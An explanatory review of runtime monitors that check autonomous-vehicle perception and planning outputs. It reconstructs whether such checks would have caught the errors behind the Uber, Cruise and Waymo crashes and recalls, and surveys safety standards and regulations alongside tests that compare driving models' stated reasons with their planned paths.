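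After a monitor identifies a fault, the car still has to assess whether it matters. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) starts from an identified failure and generates other plausible scenes, such as one with a pedestrian the camera may have missed. It then estimates how much more dangerous the car's planned path would be in those scenes than in the one the car perceives. The method predicted dangerous failures better than the baselines, but the researchers had not yet combined it with a module that identifies failures, and they still needed to make it faster.

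### Finding a fault without a second sensor

Comparing detectors requires a car with several of them, and extra sensors are expensive. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that works with a single camera. For each possible fault, the monitor predicts what a set of measurements would be if that fault were present, then compares the predictions with the real measurements.

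The monitor gives every possible fault a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each measurement, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that measurement under the fault in question, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. In a made-up example, three faults start with equal weights. The camera image contains unusually few distinctive points, and then shows little movement:

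| Possible fault | Probability of few points | Weight afterwards | Probability of little movement | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor light | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
| Camera spinning | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Broken lens | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

For poor light, the second step gives 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42. It gives 0.03 and 0.02 for the other faults, so poor light's share of the total is 0.42 / 0.47 = 0.89. Few distinctive points in the image could mean poor light or a spinning camera, but a spinning camera would also make the image move.

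An active version of the monitor chooses movements that make the possible faults easier to distinguish. For each movement, it calculates how much the expected measurements would differ between faults, and between each fault and normal operation. It then picks a movement that makes these differences large, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path.

Han and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a spacecraft that observes an asteroid with one camera. They used six measurements, including the number of distinctive points and the sharpness of the image, and simulated 30 examples of each fault to learn what to expect. Every method, even a simple set of fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the active version identified mild ones.

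The method has drawbacks for a car. It assumes only one fault at a time, so it does not cover cases where the camera and lidar detectors both miss the same pedestrian. A spacecraft can turn to give its camera a different view without leaving its orbit, but a car with fixed cameras would have to change its speed or its path through traffic. The test simulated three faults (a rotating camera, a broken lens and extreme lighting), so it does not show whether the monitor could find a detector that misses one pedestrian in a clear picture.

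## Would these monitors have caught the errors behind real crashes?

For a few crashes, official documents record what the driving software detected and when, in enough detail to apply the rules by hand. The verdicts below are reconstructions, since the investigators and manufacturers do not report running such monitors on the recordings. Their timelines also omit confidence scores, so applying several of the rules requires an assumption.

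### Tempe: one pedestrian, three classes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains this timeline:

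| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | radar | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | lidar | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | lidar | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | lidar | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | lidar | switches several times between vehicle and other | stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | lidar | bicycle | stationary |
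| 2.5 | lidar | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | lidar | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | lidar | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so ordinary diagnostics had nothing to detect.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the system had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, the software usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software predicted that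 she would either stay still or move along the left lane, and neither prediction put her in the car's path.

### When a class rule would have fired

A rule that an object must keep its class would have fired early enough for the car to stop, if the engineers had written it broadly. The exact time depends on the version:

| Version of the rule | First change that breaks it | Time left | Distance left |
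|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and lidar must agree on the class | vehicle to other | 5.2 s | 100 m |
| The lidar class must never change | other to vehicle | 4.2 s | 80 m |
| "Other" means "no class yet", and an object must keep its first real class | vehicle to other | about 3.8 s | 72 m |
| Only changes between real classes count | vehicle to bicycle | 2.6 s | 48 m |
| The five-frame cyclist rule | bicycle to other | 1.5 s | 26 m |

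(The distances assume a steady 20 metres a second and start from NTSB's figure of 74 metres at 3.9 seconds.)

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach, so a stop from 72 km/h took about 42 metres. All versions except the cyclist rule leave enough distance to stop, though the version that counts only real classes leaves just six metres to spare.

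These times assume that the monitor recognises the woman as the same object after each change, but NTSB investigators found that the software treated her as a new object every time. If it also gave her a new track identity, which the timeline does not show, a rule that matches objects by identity would have found no match at each change and raised no alarm before the impact. PerceMon's rule about confident objects might have fired instead, but only if the new object's confidence was above 0.8. Matching objects by position would avoid the problem.

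It is also unclear what the car should have done with the alarm. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and NTSB gives no figure for how often the system reclassified harmless objects on those drives. If it did so often, a car that braked at every change would have been unusable. A warning sound for the operator would have been less disruptive. She was looking down towards her phone from about six seconds until one second before impact, and the car's only audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. An alarm triggered by the class change 4.2 seconds before impact would have come four seconds earlier than that alert. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

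### What the rule would not have revealed

An alarm about changing classes would lead engineers to examine the classifier, but the more serious weakness was in prediction, which could not follow a person across the road unless her class stayed the same. If the lidar had classed her as "other" in every frame, the class rule would have been satisfied. Prediction would still have treated her as stationary, and the car would have ignored her until she was directly in its path.

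A check between tracking and prediction could have exposed this error by comparing each predicted position with the object's later position. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that the pedestrian would stay still. If she walked at 1.4 metres a second and the check tolerated an error of one metre, it would have fired about 4.5 seconds before impact, slightly earlier than the lidar class rule. The monitor would have to keep its own record of positions, because the software discarded an object's position history whenever it changed the object's class.

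No check on perception would have revealed the delay in braking. The software correctly placed an object in the car's path and detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold back emergency braking for one second because it was concerned about false alarms, and the car covered another 19 metres in that time. By then, even the hardest braking the design permitted could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking merely to reduce the force of an impact. The car therefore sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

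Uber addressed both weaknesses. It changed the prediction module to keep an object's history when the object's class changed and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber replayed the crash with the new software, the system classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, that version contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much each repair contributed.

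Uber's system switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the woman's movement and found that this braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. It would have avoided the collision in 17 variants and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest that an independent second system that could brake the car could have done more than an alarm about object classes.

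### Correct detections, wrong predictions

On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the software at first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out. The bus then slowed down, but the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

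The check that a vanished object must be hidden would have correctly raised no alarm, because the rear section did hide the front. The filing doesn't describe any flicker or change of class. The error was in prediction, so the check that compares predicted positions with later ones is again the most promising. If the bus had been moving at 8 metres a second and slowing by 2 metres per second squared, a prediction of constant speed would have been wrong by one metre after one second and by about 2.5 metres after 1.6 seconds.

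Cruise gives no speeds or distances, so it is impossible to tell whether that would have been soon enough. It also does not state whether the tracker registered that the rear section was slowing. If the tracker's figures also relied on the hidden front, comparing them with the prediction would have shown no conflict, and the monitor would have needed raw radar or lidar measurements to catch the error.

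Prediction also failed on 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, when a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* identifies the risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. In a statement printed by Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

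A rule on the tracker's output alone might have caught this, for example by requiring any vehicle moving faster than 20 km/h to point roughly in its direction of travel. Drivers rarely reverse that fast, but a pickup travelling backwards above that speed would break the rule in every frame. The tracker may have been entirely right about the pickup. In that case, the alarm would mean that the usual assumption about how vehicles move did not hold for this one, rather than that the tracker had made an error.

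In the recall form's field for the cause of the defect, Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", as Cruise did for the bus crash. When NHTSA acknowledged the pickup recall, it asked Waymo to amend the filing with the name and description of the components involved.

### The pedestrian who dropped out of the track

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her for about six metres as it tried to pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the data, and Cruise (2024) filed a partly blacked-out version of the analysis with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together a single timeline from that material:

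| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses her track; from here on, it classifies and tracks her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer because it detects occupied space ahead |
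| 0 | Impact at 30 km/h, which the software registers as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The robotaxi stops and almost immediately starts moving again |
| 8.8 | Final stop |

The woman was on the Nissan's bonnet or roof when the robotaxi lost her track. Her bounding box therefore probably overlapped the Nissan's, and the rule about vanished objects would have counted her as hidden. A flicker assertion would have fired when her track returned, but the published material does not show exactly when that was. Exponent calculated that to avoid her completely, the robotaxi had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in the lane. Any later alarm could only have made the impact less severe.

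A rule against overlapping objects, applied to predicted positions, could have given the earliest warning, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's impact. It would have flagged a real danger rather than a mistake, because the paths of the two other objects did meet. The robotaxi's software checked whether either object would cross its own path, but did not check whether the two would collide with each other.

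The dragging had a different cause, an error about where the impact occurred. The collision detection system located impacts using the latest tracking data. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, and her recorded position was wrong. The system concluded that the car had been hit from the side, and its response to a side impact was to pull over. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. A class rule would not have helped, because the system responded to every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

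This is the clearest case for a cross-module check. A quarter of a second before impact, the robotaxi was braking for something directly ahead, yet the collision system then reported a side impact. A rule that treats those two reports as incompatible when they occur within, say, half a second of each other would have fired at the impact, 1.8 seconds before the car moved off. The rule would sometimes be wrong, for example when a car brakes for traffic ahead and another vehicle hits its side, but that mistake would only leave the car blocking a lane until a person had looked at the scene.

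The left front wheel ran over the woman within a quarter of a second of the impact. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them. Koopman argues that a car that has just lost track of a pedestrian after a probable collision should not move without at least an override from the remote operators. As with the simulated deer, the software discarded strong recent evidence once the detections stopped. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the map misplaced that lane's edge.

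Cruise's remedy, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), was an update to the collision detection system that would have kept the car where it was. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 16 million to 160 million kilometres. A special rule for such a rare event is hard to tune. If it raised one false alarm per million kilometres, it would produce 16 to 160 false alarms for each real case.

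### Recalls and a crash in 2025 and 2026

Some recent faults lie outside perception. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which, on faster roads, the car may slow down but not stop after it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and followed an incident in San Antonio in which a Waymo car entered a flooded road, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The car had detected the hazard, so a monitor of the detections would have found no error. A rule would have to cover the car's response, for example by requiring it to stop before any water it has classed as impassable.

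Other descriptions fit more than one kind of fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. A persistence rule might have fired if perception stopped detecting the lights, but not if planning decided to go despite them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a defect in which cars may drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they prioritise avoiding other hazards "and/or" fail to recognise the zone. That wording leaves open whether perception was at fault.

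On 23 January 2026 in Santa Monica, a nine-year-old ran into the road between two stopped vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 27 km/h braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released in March, gives only preliminary facts, with no official cause to test a rule against. PerceMon's rule about confident objects could well have fired as she came into view, but that would not have been evidence of a perception error, as with the child who steps out from behind a parked van.

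## What place do these monitors have in today's cars and safety standards?

A monitor's alarm protects people only if the car responds to it. The mildest response is to record the data for engineers and drive on. The car can also slow down, stop using the faulty module, or come to a halt. A controlled halt is usually called a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines this as a manoeuvre that minimises risks in traffic by "stopping the vehicle in a safe condition".

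When a monitor raises an alarm, slowing down is often a sensible first step. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop from 54 km/h and about 8 metres from 36 km/h. If the alarm is false, the passengers lose a few seconds. Stopping is a more drastic response. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues point out in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) that a car at high speed on a highway may have no safe place to stop, and that a car without a driver cannot simply hand over control.

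Another option is to keep driving with a simpler system. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplex architecture, in which a monitor checks a complex component and passes control to a more conservative, trusted one when the complex component violates its specification. This works only if the trusted component can handle the situation in which the complex one failed.

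The right response also depends on the failure mode. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights and distorted the perception output in about half of them. Missed objects, ghost objects, blind regions and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in reported positions reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. Results from one junction can't establish a general ranking of these errors, but they suggest that ghost objects should not be treated as merely a cause of unnecessary braking.

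### The Connected Dependability Cage

A group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany has built both a monitor and the response to its alarms. The 2024 version compares a camera detector's object list with a lidar detector's, but only inside a zone around the car that grows with speed and shifts with the steering angle. Ignoring objects outside the zone avoids many of the harmless disagreements that comparing the full lists would produce.

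Inside the zone, the program compares each lidar object with each camera object. Two objects match if they have the same class and their distance, width and height differ by less than set thresholds. Because the two sensors deliver data at different rates, the program raises the alarm only when an unmatched object's time stamp is older than a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, for example, a car at 15 metres a second would travel 4.5 metres before the alarm.

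The algorithm has two gaps. If both lists are empty, it counts them as consistent, so a pedestrian whom both detectors miss raises no alarm. It also lets one camera object match several lidar objects, and it does not compare how far left or right the objects are. For example, two pedestrians of similar size might stand 12 metres ahead, one on each side of the lane. If the camera detector finds only one of them, both lidar objects match it, and the program reports agreement. Pairing each object with at most one partner, as Antonante and colleagues did in Apollo, would close the second gap.

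Aslam and colleagues tested the program on a stationary model car, one-eighth of full size, in a laboratory:

| Object in front of the car | Detected by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden pedestrian outside the zone | lidar only | consistent |
| Wooden pedestrian inside the zone | lidar only | inconsistent |
| Traffic light inside the zone | lidar and camera | consistent |

All three results were as intended, but they show little more than that the program runs correctly. Both detectors also used the same network design and took distances from the same lidar camera, so an error in its measurements could have affected both lists equally.

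The full design appeared two years later. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, pair the agreement check, which they call the Function Monitor, with an Anomaly Monitor that looks for scenes unlike the training data. The two alarms lead to different responses:

| Alarm | Intended first response | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| One detector disagrees with the majority | leave its list out of the fusion | stop, or call a remote operator |
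| The scene is unlike the training data | switch to a perception path without AI | stop, or call a remote operator |

The path without AI groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It needs no training data, so unfamiliar scenes do not affect it the way they affect a neural network. But it can fail in other ways, for example when a person lying on the road does not fit the cylinder.

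The Anomaly Monitor reads camera images and can use several methods, including an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The network learns to rebuild familiar scenes well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the image contains something new. Unlike a check on object lists, this method can work when no detector has reported the new object.

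The researchers tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first scenario, they fixed a poster of a car to a box and put it in the road. The camera detector reported a truck, while the lidar detector reported no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the Function Monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. With only two detectors, the monitor could not have identified which detector's list to exclude.

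In the second scenario, a person lay on the road. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unusual posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the detector on the recording, it recognised the person as a pedestrian on the next run, and the Anomaly Monitor raised no alarm. This shows how alarms can supply training data, but because the test repeated the same scene, it does not establish that the detector would recognise another person in another place.

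Aslam and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative and give no rates of missed errors or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately. The emergency stop worked in a real car in two staged scenes, but the switch to the path without AI, which would let the car keep driving, is still a design that they have not validated. The group plans quantitative tests on public roads.

### What standards and regulations ask for

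The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in fog. Aslam and colleagues argue that both standards assume complete written requirements, which a trained detector doesn't have. A monitor's rule that a cyclist must stay a cyclist supplies a small part of those requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

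The standard most relevant to these monitors is UL 4600, which covers the safety argument for an autonomous vehicle. According to Castelino and colleagues, it recommends runtime monitoring of safety-related faults and violated design assumptions. One such assumption might be that the lidar and camera clocks agree to within 0.05 seconds. The recommendation concerns what to monitor and leaves the method open, so an engineer could use a temporal-logic formula, a model assertion or an ordinary hardware check.

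Regulators often use "monitoring" to mean something other than runtime checks. The European Commission defines in-service monitoring as data that the manufacturer collects, together with data from other sources, as evidence of how safely the system performs in the field. This means watching a fleet over months, whereas a runtime monitor checks one car's output several times a second. A runtime monitor could contribute to the evidence, such as the number of class changes per thousand kilometres, but the duty to gather evidence does not require manufacturers to run logical checks in the car.

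The EU regulation is in force, with amendments up to March 2026, and applies to fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It explicitly treats false and missed detections as a safety issue even when no component has failed. Manufacturers applying for approval must describe how the system handles failures, including its minimal risk manoeuvre, and the conditions under which it calls a remote operator. An alarm from a perception monitor could be one of those conditions.

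The United Nations rules are newer. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. They consist of two texts, because countries belong to different treaties:

- UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, which takes the deadline to the end of January 2027.
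- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start bringing all or part of such a text into its own law, and must give its reasons in writing if it decides that it cannot.

Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The draft global text requires the system to detect and respond to objects but mandates no specific technology, according to a law firm's analysis, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore cite runtime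 checks in its safety case but would not have to.

China has gone further towards a fixed response. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the person responsible for taking over from a partly automated system fails to do so, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It should stop at the roadside, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The choice between the two can matter a great deal, as it did when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

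### What manufacturers disclose

Manufacturers' accounts give limited information about how such checks are used in practice. When Waymo said that explicit object lists allow checks while the car drives, it did not specify which rules its robotaxis apply or what a car does after a violation. Tesla used its triggers to choose recordings for retraining, and Kang, Arechiga and colleagues used model assertions at a large developer to find errors in recorded data. None of these examples documents a production car slowing down because a detection broke a logical rule.

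### When there is no object list

Some newer driving software uses a single end-to-end model to turn sensor data into a planned path. If the model has no separate perception module, it may not output object classes for a rule to check. Some models also output a list of objects, called auxiliary detections, and rules for object lists still work on these. But the path may not depend on the list, so the model could detect a pedestrian correctly and consistently and still plan a path that would hit her.

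Other models put their reasoning into words. These vision-language-action models take in images and produce both a short text and a path. This is what remains of the earlier rules in each case:

| Rule | If the model also lists objects | If it gives only a reason and a path |
|---|---|---|
| An object keeps its class | still works | nothing to check |
| An object does not flicker | still works | nothing to check |
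| Camera and lidar agree | needs a separate detector | needs a separate detector |
| Positions do not jump between frames | still works | applies to the car's own planned positions |
| Two outputs must be compatible | compare the list with the path | compare the reason with the path |

Signal Temporal Logic, which copes badly with a changing number of objects, suits a planned path well, because a path always has the same few quantities. If the stated reason is "keep lane", for example, an engineer could require the car to stay within 1.5 metres of the lane's centre for the 6.4 seconds that the plan covers:

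```
□[0, 6.4]  |offset from lane centre| < 1.5
```

Rules about jumps between consecutive plans need more care. Two plans made 0.1 seconds apart cover almost the same period, so they should usually be similar, but the plan should change abruptly when a child runs into the road.

### Comparing the stated reason with the path

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (*Drive the Thoughts*, 2026) tested the last rule in the table on Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. They ran the model in a simulator built from recordings of real drives and collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths.

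First they checked by hand whether the reasons made sense. A third of them did not, mostly because the text described something that was not there. In one case the model gave "keep distance to the lead vehicle" as its plan, although that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons for staying in the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

In 26 of the 100 pairs with a reliable reason, the path did not follow the reason. The researchers compared three ways of detecting these mismatches automatically. The simplest translates the reason and the path into actions from a fixed list and checks whether they match. The other two give the reason and the path to a judge, usually a large language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

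In one version, the judge receives only raw waypoints, which are positions measured from the car's starting point and direction. These are misleading on a bend. In one example, the lane curved right, and the model's text described nudging left around a trash bin. The car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of its centre to 0.54 metres left. But the judge wrongly flagged a contradiction because the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading.

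The lane-aware version adds this information. It takes possible routes from a detailed map, picks the one the path follows most closely, and gives the judge the path's distance from the lane's centre at each waypoint.

The researchers scored the monitors with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 is 1 for a perfect monitor, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. These are some of the results:

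| Monitor | Judge | Inconsistencies found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | none | 9 | 13 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Raw waypoints | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Matching actions had a lower F1 than a monitor that flagged all 100 pairs, which would score 0.41. The lane information helped all four judges tested, mainly by removing false alarms on bends. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to this information, which may explain part of the gain.

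Speed is a problem because Alpamayo makes 10 plans a second, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the better judges, took 3.75 seconds to assess one. At 15 metres a second, the car would travel 56 metres in that time. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, took about 0.1 seconds and could almost keep up, but nearly half its alarms were false. The researchers did not time Claude Opus 5.5.

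The alarm threshold can be set to suit the response. If only a score of 1 raises an alarm, 77 to 88 per cent of the lane-aware monitor's alarms are correct, depending on the judge, but it detects at most 42 per cent of the inconsistencies. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for a disruptive response such as a fallback manoeuvre. If every score up to 4 raises an alarm, the monitor detects at least 88 per cent of the inconsistencies, but most of its alarms are false, which is acceptable only if the response is to save the plan for review.

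An inconsistent plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and the lane-aware monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 flagged seven of them, along with 18 safe ones. The other two unsafe paths matched the text, so even a perfect comparison of path and text would have missed them.

The comparison also relied on people removing the 50 unreliable reasons beforehand, which nobody can do in a moving car. The 50 pairs with those reasons contained another eight unsafe paths. If the model describes a gap in traffic that does not exist and then steers into it, the reason and the path still agree.
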